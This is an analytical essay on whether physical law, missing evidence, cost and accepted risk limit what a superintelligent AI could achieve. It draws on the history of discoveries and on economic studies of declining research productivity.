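# Physical and Scientific Limits on What Greater Intelligence Can Achieve

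## The argument and its premises

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone will build it and about how much it could do in science and technology.

The high expectations go back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers took Good's reasoning as the starting point for a long analysis in *The Singularity* (2010). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a different text from Dario Amodei's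 essay of that name, quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil as expecting something like 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century.

Sceptics reply that a shortage of thought is rarely what holds science and engineering back. Their case runs roughly like this:

1. People can make a major discovery only once, and they tend to make the easiest ones first.
2. What remains runs up against physical law, against a lack of evidence or resources, or against the danger that people will accept.
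3. More intelligence moves none of these limits much.
4. So greater intelligence will achieve far less than its admirers expect.

The first premise combines two claims. The claim that discoveries happen once is close to a truism (the physicist Richard Feynman remarked that people discover the laws of nature, like America, only once). The claim that the easy ones come first is empirical, and David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, explains it by analogy with a fishing pond. The first fish an angler catches live in the shallows and bite at anything, while those left over are shrewder and live deeper down. Catching shrewder fish takes a cleverer angler, but reaching deeper ones takes a longer line. If the remaining discoveries are mostly like the shrewd fish, a superintelligence might find them easy, and the first premise would not support the conclusion. Thorstad argues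 for something narrower than that conclusion, since he doubts only that AI systems can keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate. In its summary of his paper, the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, accepts that AI could speed up research but still expects diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort adds less than the one before.

The argument works only if the list in its second premise is complete. Some results require only thought, such as a proof from axioms that mathematicians already accept, or the discovery of a pattern in data published years ago. If there are many such results, the premise leaves out much that intelligence alone could achieve.

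The argument depends mostly on its third premise. The premise's best-known advocate is probably the technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium. Kelly coined the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back. He argues that even if the best physicists were a thousand times smarter, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a particle collider. But Kelly also expects AI to accelerate discovery significantly. He denies only that the results would arrive at once, which is much weaker than saying that intelligence moves the limits very little.

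The conclusion is a comparison with what admirers expect, so its truth depends on which admirers one has in mind. Even a tenth of the progress Kurzweil predicts for the century would amount to 2,000 years of progress, which would fall far short of his expectations but still transform the world.

### Intelligence and superintelligence

Intelligence, for the purposes of this argument, is the ability to find means to ends across many different tasks. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the idea a mathematical form in 2007:

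Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more than complex ones. An agent scores well if it does well on average across all these environments.

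Under this definition, intelligence just means success at reaching goals, so the claim that more intelligence would achieve little comes close to contradicting itself. Treating laboratories, budgets and instruments as part of the environment avoids this problem. If two agents are in the same environment with the same equipment, the more intelligent one will generally achieve more, and the third premise is a claim about how much more. Even AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score but that no real computer can run, does not get the highest reward in every environment, only the highest average across them.

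*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, since revised), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, gives the most exacting description of superintelligence. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system about as capable as a median human, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Such a system must, for example, reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain.

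DeepMind's definition of superintelligence is more demanding than the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It also settles part of the dispute in advance, because a system that meets it can, by definition, do at least what an entire research field does in a decade. Someone who accepts the definition and still defends the argument has to hold either that a decade of a field's work would not amount to much or that nobody can build such a system.

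The kind of superiority also matters. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, recounts Bostrom's distinction between a mind that thinks faster than humans, a collective of many smaller minds, and a mind that thinks better. A faster mind would still have to wait six months for a six-month drug trial to end, though a mind that thinks better might have designed a trial that needed only three.

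### Ceilings and frictions

A ceiling is a limit on what anyone can achieve, however intelligent they are. A friction slows progress, but time, resources or better ideas can overcome it.

Boiling a kettle involves both a ceiling and a friction. Heating a litre of water from 20 to 100 degrees Celsius takes about 334 kilojoules of heat, and no kettle design changes that. The two-minute wait is a friction, because a more powerful element would shorten it. The ceiling applies to the heat the water must absorb, not to the electricity an ordinary kettle uses, because a heat pump can in principle draw part of that heat from the surrounding air.

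Genewein and colleagues similarly distinguish fundamental limitations from "mere frictions", but they count an obstacle as fundamental if it halts progress for a number of years or more, which is a looser test than permanence. The obstacles they list, such as running out of good training data, are also obstacles to making AI more intelligent, whereas the argument here is mostly about what an intelligence could do once it existed. An obstacle to one need not be an obstacle to the other. For example, AI could improve quickly while fusion reactors still took years to build.

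### Four classes of limit

**What physical law forbids.** Nobody can build a wheel that turns forever while driving a mill, because the energy to drive the mill would have to come from nowhere. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same reasoning to power stations. A superintelligence would still need a source of energy, and its engines, like ours, could not exceed the Carnot efficiency, the greatest share of heat that an engine can turn into work between two given temperatures. If physicists have these laws right, no amount of intelligence could overcome such limits. The DeepMind report lists them in a table, along with limits from logic and computation.

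**What nobody can discover, for want of evidence.** Take the weather in London on a particular afternoon a year from now. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that a small error in the starting measurements grows roughly exponentially. If δ is that starting error, Δ the largest error that still leaves a useful forecast and λ the rate of growth, then the forecast lasts for a time of about

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

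The length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. In a system where errors double every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise would add only about twenty days to the forecast. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by the research group AI Impacts, adds that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some error at the scale of atoms, and that this error can make the motion of large objects unpredictable surprisingly soon. A more intelligent forecaster can make better use of the same measurements, and can often predict averages when it can't predict details, but it can't use reasoning to recover measurements that nobody took.

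Some things are possible but would take too much money or computation. Chemists know how to extract the gold dissolved in seawater, but treating enough water costs more than the gold is worth. Greater intelligence could ease limits like this one by finding a cheaper process. Similarly, working through every possible game of chess is logically possible but would take far too much computation. Chess programs still beat every human player, because better search methods let them ignore nearly all of those games. A goal may therefore be achievable even when one method of reaching it is impractical.

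**What people judge too dangerous.** An ordinary car could cross a town at 150 kilometres an hour, but the town forbids it. Residents might allow a higher speed if cars had better brakes, then lower it again after one bad accident. Greater intelligence can reduce the danger or show that people have overestimated it, but people still decide how much danger to accept. Genewein and colleagues include a deliberate slowdown of this kind among the things that could hold back AI itself, but they add that commercial and international competition may override it.

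Real projects usually face several of these limits together. A drug trial takes years because bodies respond slowly, patients cost money to recruit, and doctors will not give an unproven compound to thousands of people at once. If the danger were lower, the evidence would arrive sooner. The third premise is therefore hard to judge by considering each limit separately.

### Three conclusions that people confuse

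People who accept that the premises are broadly right tend to draw one of three separate conclusions as if they were the same: that some ceiling exists, that it is near human ability, or that progress towards it will be slow. For example, a system might in one year reach a ceiling just above the best human experts, or take three centuries to approach one far beyond them.

Hardly anyone denies that some ceiling exists. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence very seriously, write that it would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they do not promise that it could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. The closest thing to a denial is a kind of growth model in which intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time. In one that Bostrom proposed, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and reaches infinity at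 18. Few people would take the last step literally, and in finite systems such curves normally level off into an S-shape. Evidence on whether a ceiling exists comes from physics and mathematics, either as a proof that something is impossible or as an experiment that breaks the law on which the proof relied. Kelly argues instead that since no other physical quantity is infinite, intelligence is presumably finite too. Even if he is right, the ceiling could be at almost any height.

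The premise that *the ceiling lies near human ability* is much more contested. Kelly raises the possibility, asking what evidence there is that the limit is not us. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject it in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand sequential transistor steps to match each firing of a neuron, it could still do the work of human thought ten thousand times faster. This is a decent argument that the speed of human thought is nowhere near the limit. It doesn't show how much better the thinking could become, and faster thinking would barely shorten a task that consists mostly of waiting for an experiment.

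Sotala reaches the same answer more cautiously. He accepts that there are real limits on prediction but observes that this doesn't mean humans are close to them. His paper shows why poor performance by human experts is hard to interpret as evidence. The psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experts perform. Chess masters and weather forecasters did well, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists did badly. Shanteau traced much of the difference to feedback, since forecasters learn quickly whether they were right and people in the weaker professions often don't. Poor performance can therefore mean either that little improvement is possible, as would be the case if the stock market were simply unpredictable, or that nobody has had the chance to learn. Better evidence would come from tasks where machines have already passed the best humans, and from measuring the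 headroom, the distance between what people do today and what physical law allows.

Even a low ceiling would not quite establish the sceptics' conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that small advantages in technology and planning have often been decisive, and they cite the Spanish conquest of the Americas. The example is weaker than they suggest, because smallpox and local allies contributed a great deal to the conquest. Still, a modest lead over every human expert in every field at once would add up to more than a modest advantage.

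Thorstad gives the most careful defense of the claim that *progress will be slow*. He argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion need to give strong evidence for sustained, accelerating growth and have not done so, though he does not say that an explosion is physically impossible. Growth that looks unstoppable often ends, as it did after a well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to the accelerating growth of earlier centuries, predicted an infinite population in 2026. Good, Kurzweil and Bostrom take the opposite view. Bostrom thought it highly likely that the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence would take between minutes and a few years. Sotala holds only that nobody can rule out a rapid rise.

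"Slow" also needs a standard of comparison. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing by 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty. He considers even the second too slow to count as an explosion, though most people would find it alarming.

Comparing two rates would help to settle the matter. A field's progress equals its research effort multiplied by its research productivity, which is the progress each unit of effort yields. If AI makes effort grow by 30 percent a year while productivity falls by 10 percent, progress speeds up by 17 percent a year. Progress slows only if a fall in one factor outweighs the gain in the other. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available to AI, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year, though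 they stress that this is uncertain. They also limit their optimism about automated researchers to the thinking part of research. It would therefore also help to know how much of a particular field's working time goes to experiments that computers cannot speed up.

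## Discoveries that can be made only once

The claim that easy discoveries come first is appealing in large part because a handful of people worked out electricity and radioactivity with tabletop equipment.

### From the battery to element 117

In 1800 the Italian physicist Alessandro Volta described the first battery, a stack of zinc and silver discs with brine-soaked cardboard between them. It gave experimenters their first electric current that kept flowing. Twenty years later Hans Christian Oersted, a professor in Copenhagen, saw a compass needle move near a wire connected to a battery, which showed that electricity and magnetism were related. In 1831 Michael Faraday, in London, wound two coils of wire around an iron ring and connected one to a battery. A current appeared in the other coil only briefly, when he made or broke the connection. Faraday concluded that changing magnetism produces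 electricity, and the generators in power stations still work on that principle. All three men worked alone or with an assistant or two, and a school laboratory could repeat their experiments in an afternoon.

Discovering radioactivity took little more. Early in 1896, a few months after the discovery of X-rays, the French physicist Henri Becquerel suspected that uranium salts gave off similar rays when sunlight made them glow. To test this, he laid the salts on photographic plates wrapped in black paper and put them in the sun. When the sky clouded over, he put everything away in a drawer. According to the American Physical Society's *March 1, 1896*, he developed the plates anyway, expecting a faint image, and found a very clear one, which showed that the salts didn't need sunlight. According to IN2P3's *1896 : The first clue of a new phenomenon*, he soon found that uranium salts that never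 glow do the same, which meant that the radiation came from the uranium itself. Marie Curie then measured the radiation with a sensitive electrometer that her husband Pierre had helped to invent, and in 1898 the two of them announced two new elements, polonium and radium. The next step was much harder, and Marie Curie spent years processing tonnes of ore to obtain about a tenth of a gram of a radium compound.

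Element 117, now called tennessine, took far more people and equipment. Physicists made its 117-proton nucleus by firing calcium nuclei, which have 20 protons, at berkelium nuclei, which have 97. Berkelium does not occur in nature, and only Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee could make enough of it. Its staff irradiated material in a reactor for 250 days and spent another 90 separating out 22 milligrams of berkelium, half of which would decay within 327 days. Missing paperwork then sent the shipment back and forth across the Atlantic five times, according to Inside Science, a physics news service. An institute in the Russian city of Dimitrovgrad spread the berkelium onto titanium foil, and an accelerator in Dubna, near Moscow, bombarded it in two 70-day runs.

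The experiment produced six detectable atoms. *Synthesis of a New Element with Atomic Number Z = 117* (Oganessian, Abdullin and colleagues, 2010) reports two forms of the element, with half-lives of about 14 and 78 thousandths of a second. The beam delivered about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ calcium nuclei, roughly seven billion billion for each atom detected. The paper had 33 authors, and a separate group of 72 scientists later confirmed the result in Germany.

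The blog Slate Star Codex contrasts this with phosphorus, which the alchemist Hennig Brand discovered around 1669 by boiling down urine. But elements are a favourable example for the sceptics. There is only one element for each number of protons, and the heaviest ones decay almost at once, so chemists were bound to find the stable ones first. Thought alone also could not have created element 117.

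Even so, a better idea mattered a great deal. Physicists had made earlier heavy elements by firing nuclei such as nickel and zinc at lead and bismuth, but Oganessian and colleagues write that the yield fell so steeply for heavier elements that it practically ruled out going further. Their laboratory reached elements 114 through 118 by firing calcium at heavier, radioactive targets instead. The falling yield was therefore a friction, although getting past it took a nuclear reactor as well as an idea.

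### Four versions of the argument

In a lecture at Cornell University called "Seeking New Laws", Feynman (1964) said of finding the fundamental laws of physics, "It is like the discovery of America – you only discover it once." The wording is from his book of the lectures, *The Character of Physical Law*. He doubted that physicists could go on finding new laws for a thousand years. He thought that either they would find them all, or experiments would become harder and more expensive while the remaining exceptions became less and less interesting.

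Feynman meant only the fundamental laws. He expected people to keep studying how those laws give rise to biology, for example, and to explore other planets. He also thought that much of the difficulty was in guessing the laws. He argued that when physicists get stuck, they have already tried every method that worked before, so the next discovery must come from a new way of thinking. This makes it hard to cite him as evidence that more intelligence would make little difference.

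The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that some sciences have a limited subject. Geographers can finish mapping the Earth, and chemists can finish working out the principles by which molecules behave, even though the number of possible reactions is enormous. Stent thought molecular genetics had largely reached that point, and he took the rapid progress of his time as a sign that the end was close, since faster progress exhausts a limited subject sooner. Kurzweil draws the opposite conclusion from the same acceleration. The year after Stent's book appeared, Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered an enzyme that copies RNA back into DNA, which most biologists had thought did not happen.

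John Horgan, a science journalist, extended the argument to science as a whole in *The End of Science* (1996). He expected research to continue, with scientists filling in the details of evolution, the structure of DNA, relativity, quantum mechanics and the big bang, while the most ambitious theorists turned to speculation that nobody could test. The physicist Leo Kadanoff told him that once you have proven that the world is lawful, "you can't do that again". In 1998, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which surprised nearly all of them. That finding could be called a detail of big bang cosmology, but almost any discovery could be called a detail of something, so Horgan's claim is very hard to test.

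The AI researcher François Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, is the only one of the four to offer a mathematical model. He observes that the founders of a field make its largest discoveries. No information theorist, for example, will ever match the impact of the 1948 paper that started the subject. To explain this, he imagines a new field with 100 possible discoveries. The importance of each discovery and the effort it requires are random numbers between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each has 100 units of effort to spend on whichever remaining discoveries add up to the most importance. Averaged over 100 simulations, the first researcher collects 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246.

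Chollet calls this decline exponential, but an exponential decline is by the same proportion at every step. Here the second researcher gets 61 percent less than the first, while the third gets only 21 percent less than the second. A more serious problem is that his researchers know in advance how important every discovery will be and how much effort it will take, so they take the best ones first. Real scientists know neither, and if Chollet's researchers chose at random, the early ones would have no such advantage.

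He then applies the idea to an AI that improves itself. Suppose its nth discovery is worth K/fⁿ, where K is a constant and f is greater than 1, so that each discovery is worth less than the one before by the same proportion. However many discoveries it makes, their total value can never exceed

K/f + K/f² + K/f³ + … = K/(f − 1)

The AI's speed depends on that total, so its speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, and progress falls towards zero. If its resources grow exponentially, it can progress steadily, or do better if they grow fast enough. The algebra is right, but the conclusion is already contained in the assumption that f is greater than 1.

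Chollet considers the objection that new fields keep appearing and bring new discoveries with them. He responds by treating the possible new fields as another finite pool that people exhaust in the same way. He gives no evidence that this pool is finite, and he says he has no data and that readers should take the model as something from a random blog.

### Once, finite, and largest first

These arguments run together three claims that are easier to judge separately.

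*A discovery can be made only once.* This is trivially true, because finding something that people already know isn't a discovery. Little is lost, because people can still use what was discovered. For example, anyone can build a generator using electromagnetic induction, which Faraday discovered.

*The stock of discoveries is finite.* This doesn't follow from the first claim. Mathematicians can discover each prime number only once, but Euclid proved that there are infinitely many. Even a finite stock can be too large to run out. Chemists often estimate that there are around 10⁶⁰ possible molecules of the size and type used in drugs, and nobody will ever make more than a tiny fraction of them. The sceptics need the much stronger claim that nearly all the important discoveries have been made.

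*The largest discoveries come first.* This doesn't follow from the other two claims. The ancient Greeks knew that rubbed amber attracts bits of straw. That discovery was easy but minor, and the discoveries that made electricity useful came more than two thousand years later. Easy discoveries probably tend to come first, but the largest do only if they are also easy, or if people can tell in advance which ones are worth the effort. This happens with oil. Companies tend to find the largest fields in a region early, partly because a large field is harder to miss. We can learn whether the same is true of the rest of nature only from the record of discovery.

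### Michelson's forecast

People have thought before that physics was nearly finished. In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, an address at the University of Chicago in July 1894, Michelson said it seemed probable that physicists had firmly established "most of the grand underlying principles". He expected further advances to come mainly from applying those principles rigorously, and he quoted an eminent physicist as saying that the future truths of physics lay in the sixth decimal place.

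Sixteen months later Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays, and the discovery of radioactivity followed within another four months. Classical physicists had anticipated neither these discoveries nor the later developments that Badash (1996) adds in *The Discovery of Radioactivity*: the electron in 1897, quantum theory in 1900 and special relativity in 1905.

Michelson was more careful than people usually remember. His sentence begins with a warning that it is never safe to say that the future holds no marvels greater than those of the past. He was also partly right about precision, since Lord Rayleigh was then on the way to discovering argon by weighing nitrogen very carefully. Michelson's colleague Robert Millikan (1938) recalls in *Biographical Memoir of Albert Abraham Michelson* that Michelson later reproached himself "unmercifully" for having repeated the remark about decimals. He doesn't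 seem to have changed his mind quickly, though. In a 1903 book based on lectures he gave in 1899, he dropped the "probable" and wrote that physicists had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws, even though by 1899 he had known about X-rays and radioactivity for three years.

One bad forecast doesn't show that every similar forecast is wrong. This one failed because new equipment revealed effects that were easy to see, not ones in the sixth decimal place. Becquerel's plate was plainly dark, and chemists had known about uranium for more than a century. But Röntgen needed an electrical discharge tube with a good vacuum, and Becquerel needed sensitive photographic plates. Becquerel also had a reason to try uranium only because Röntgen had just found X-rays.

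The same thing had happened after Volta. In 1807 and 1808 the English chemist Humphry Davy used large batteries to break up compounds that no furnace could, and isolated six metals, including sodium, potassium and calcium. They had been out of reach before the battery and were fairly easy to isolate afterwards. So the supply of easy discoveries depends on the instruments people have, and can grow as well as shrink. Sceptics can fairly reply that new instruments, particularly particle accelerators, now often cost far more than a stack of metal discs, but that doesn't show that there is nothing left to find.

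### Discoveries that came late

In *There is still plenty of low-hanging fruit in science*, Schwichtenberg argues that many easy discoveries remain because people do not always make them as soon as they could. Thousands of years passed between the invention of the wheel and that of the bicycle or the wheeled suitcase. Mathematicians took about as long to seriously explore geometry without Euclid's fifth postulate. Schwichtenberg also thinks that each discovery opens new areas with easy discoveries of their own, much as a fractal reveals more detail the closer one looks. For example, the equations of electromagnetism led to special relativity.

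The fractal is no better supported than Chollet's finite pool. Nothing guarantees that the newly opened areas are as large or as easy as the old ones. The late discoveries are better evidence, though Schwichtenberg himself gives a reason to be careful with them, which is that things look obvious once we know them. He describes an experiment in which Daphna Baratz gave students either a true research finding or its opposite, and most said they would have predicted whichever one they saw. A bicycle also needs light, strong wheels and a reasonable road, so it wasn't feasible for most of those thousands of years.

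Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, is a stronger case. The physicist Philip Wallace calculated how electrons would move in it in 1947. In 2004 Andre Geim, Konstantin Novoselov and their colleagues at the University of Manchester made it by peeling layers off a lump of graphite with sticky tape. They pressed the flakes onto an oxidised silicon wafer, on which even a single layer is visible under an ordinary microscope, and measured the graphene's electrical properties. Sticky tape dates from around 1930, and oxidised silicon wafers had been common since the 1960s. Other researchers had been cleaning graphite with tape for years and throwing the tape away. Geim and Novoselov won the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work, which a good laboratory could probably have done a few decades earlier.

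Radioactivity was discovered later than it could have been. An online biography, *Antoine Henri Becquerel*, reports that the photographic researcher Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor noticed in 1857 that uranium salts darken photographic plates, almost forty years before Becquerel did. Nobody investigated the effect well enough to explain it.

Discoveries like these weaken the sceptics' case because they were held up by a lack of attention or ideas, and a superintelligence would have plenty of both. It could search old papers for results that nobody explained, or look for cheap experiments that nobody tried. We don't know how much it would find, because we can count overlooked discoveries only after someone has made them. Graphene shows that important ones still remained in 2004, but we can't infer from a few examples whether there are a dozen more or a million.

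### Does physics already cover everyday life?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still hold that physics is in a much better state than it was in 1894. The physicist Sean Carroll has argued, in blog posts from 2010 onwards and in his book *The Big Picture* (2016), that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life. In his view, anything that happens to a table, a brain or a car battery depends on a few kinds of particle, the forces between them and gravity, and no undiscovered particle or force makes a noticeable difference.

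His argument relies on quantum field theory, the framework in which physicists describe particles and forces. Suppose an unknown particle could push on the atoms in your body. In quantum field theory, any particle that affects electrons and protons in this way can also appear when they collide with enough energy, and the strength of the effect determines how often it appears. Physicists have carried out enormous numbers of such collisions, and they would have noticed. An undiscovered particle must therefore affect ordinary matter too weakly to matter, or decay too quickly to play a part in daily life, or be too heavy for accelerators to make. If it is too heavy, the force it carries has a very short range, roughly

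R = ħ/(mc)

where m is the particle's mass, c the speed of light and ħ the reduced Planck constant. For a particle a thousand times as heavy as a proton, the range is several thousand times smaller than a proton. Very light particles could carry a force over longer distances, but sensitive measurements of the attraction between weights in a laboratory leave room only for extremely feeble ones.

Nobody could have made this argument in 1894. Physicists didn't know what kept the Sun shining, and no law known at the time explained why each chemical element gives off its own colours of light. Michelson had measured those colours in finer detail than anyone, but he underestimated how large the gaps were in the physics of ordinary things.

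Feynman had already made a looser version of Carroll's claim in his 1964 lecture. He thought a short list of particles presumably explained all ordinary phenomena, but he admitted one large gap, the forces inside the atomic nucleus. Physicists largely filled that gap in the 1970s. No experiment since then has revealed a new force that affects everyday objects, so the claim has survived about sixty years of attempts to refute it.

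I think this argument against new forces in everyday life is about as strong as arguments in science get. It could still fail if quantum field theory breaks down somewhere in the range where physicists think they have tested it, but that seems unlikely. Carroll leaves open what dark matter is and what happens inside black holes, and the answers could be very surprising without changing how a table behaves. A superintelligence probably couldn't use some unknown force to make cars float.

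But the argument gives much less support to the idea that little is left to discover. By the late 1920s physicists had the laws that govern ordinary materials. The transistor, the laser and graphene came later, and all obey those laws. Superconductivity, in which a material carries current without resistance, had been known since 1911, but nobody explained it satisfactorily until 1957. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found it in a ceramic at a higher temperature than most physicists had thought possible, and physicists still disagree about how it works there. Working out what known laws allow mostly takes thinking and calculating, so if Carroll is right, a superintelligence may have more to do without discovering any new laws.

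## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

Examples alone can't show whether easy discoveries tend to come first, because recent discoveries include both hard ones, such as element 117, and easy ones, such as graphene, which was isolated with adhesive tape. Economists have looked for better evidence by measuring how much research it takes to keep a field improving at a constant rate.

### Measuring research productivity

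The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper by four economists. They define research productivity as

research productivity = yearly growth rate / number of researchers

If ten plant breeders raise a crop's yield by 2 percent a year, and later it takes twenty to do the same, research productivity has halved. The economists estimate the number of researchers by dividing a field's research spending by the average income of men with degrees. The estimate therefore includes spending on equipment, and it counts a less able researcher, who presumably earns less, as less than one researcher.

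The main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up that pace from 1971 to 2014, but their research effort grew 18-fold, so research productivity fell by the same factor. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending give a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold. The peer-reviewed version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), also reports a fall of 18-fold.

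They found similar declines in other fields:

| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Wheat yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2007 | up 9-fold | down 11-fold |
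| Deaths from heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

Research productivity has not fallen steadily in every field. In cotton, it rose slightly if research on pesticides and other crop protection is included. In drug research, it fell to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to a fifth of that level by 2014. In cancer research, it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006.

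New fields could make up for old ones. Steam engines eventually stopped improving much, but by then people had electric motors. To test this, the economists also studied the US economy as a whole. They measured its progress by growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra workers and machines don't account for. If new fields were making up for old ones, research productivity should have held steady across the economy, but it fell by more than 5 percent a year. According to Tom Relihan, writing for MIT's business school, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

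In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that these results depend on what counts as one idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip. It rose 64,197-fold if each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971.

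At a conference that Slate Star Codex describes, Michael Webb, one of Bloom's three colleagues on the paper, defended measuring progress in percentages. If a new material makes transistors 5 percent smaller, about 5 percent more of them fit on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. This argument works well for chips but less well for medicine, where Bloom and colleagues themselves switch from percentages to years of life because life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years per decade. Guzey and colleagues calculate that, under another plausible assumption, medical research productivity rises slightly instead of declining. They also consider total factor productivity a terrible measure of innovation, and Bloom and colleagues admit that it can change for reasons other than new ideas.

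Bloom and colleagues concede part of the objection, writing that it might be more accurate to ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. It is getting harder in nearly every case they measured, but they have much weaker evidence that ideas in the ordinary sense are getting harder to find.

### Why productivity fell

Research productivity can fall for reasons other than a shortage of easy discoveries. Some people at the conference suggested that a few brilliant researchers make most of the progress in any field, so hiring more people adds little. Others blamed universities for making scientists spend too much time on grant applications. The wage adjustment partly accounts for the first explanation, because it gives less talented researchers less weight if they earn less.

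Slate Star Codex prefers the explanation that the easy discoveries are gone, and argues that nobody should have expected anything else. The US economy grew by about 2 percent a year around 1930. If growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, it would now be about 50 percent a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have been earning about $50 million a year by 2018. The example makes it hard to believe that progress should have kept up with the number of researchers, but it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from harder problems and how much from badly organised research.

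Drug research shows how difficult it is to separate these causes. Thorstad cites figures from Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), who found that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Scannell's group attributed the decline partly to stricter regulators and partly to competition from the good drugs that doctors already prescribe. An old ulcer drug that works well and costs little makes it harder to sell a new one, even if the new one was easy to discover.

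The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who co-wrote the chip study) proposed another cause in 2009, which he called the burden of knowledge. Every discovery adds to what the next generation has to learn before it can contribute. Jones found that American inventors were getting their first patents later, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. In fields with more to learn, teams were larger and inventors more specialised, but the age at first patent hardly varied between fields. He suggested that people in these fields learn a smaller part of the subject rather than study for longer. On this account, research can get harder even if the remaining discoveries are no more difficult than the old ones, because each researcher knows a smaller share of what there is to know.

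The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that the number of first-rate results grows only in proportion to the logarithm of total effort, so equal steps forward take exponentially growing effort. Suppose the first discovery in a field takes one unit of effort and each later one takes twice as much as the one before. Then n discoveries take 2ⁿ − 1 units in total. A million units is enough for 19 discoveries and a billion is enough for 29, so a thousand times the effort produces only ten more.

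Rescher thought that instruments were largely responsible. Once scientists have found everything that one generation of telescopes or accelerators can reveal, they need a more powerful and expensive generation to find anything new. His rule is plausible for particle physics. It's harder to apply to science as a whole, because someone has to decide which results are first-rate, and scientists may raise their standards as results become more common.

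### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive. They call a paper disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the older work it built on. For each paper, they count the later papers that cite only that paper (a), those that cite both it and its references (b), and those that cite only its references (c). The index is

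(a − b) / (a + b + c)

and runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is 0.4. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62. In the physical sciences, the average fell from 0.36 for papers published in 1945 to about zero for those published in 2010.

In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that missing data had produced most of the fall. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, and the paper gets the highest possible score as soon as anyone cites it. Most of these papers do have references in print. Such entries are more common among older papers, so the average score falls over time. Holst and colleagues found that a plotting error had left these entries out of the original charts of scores, though the analysis included them. When they simulated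 researchers who cite at random, the index fell in much the same way.

In a 2025 reply, Park, Leahey and Funk removed the papers without references and used the data and index their critics preferred. They still found a statistically significant decline, which they argued was large. They also objected that their critics' database contained nearly three times as many papers without references as their own did. Both sides could be partly right, since missing references might explain much of the original decline but not all of it.

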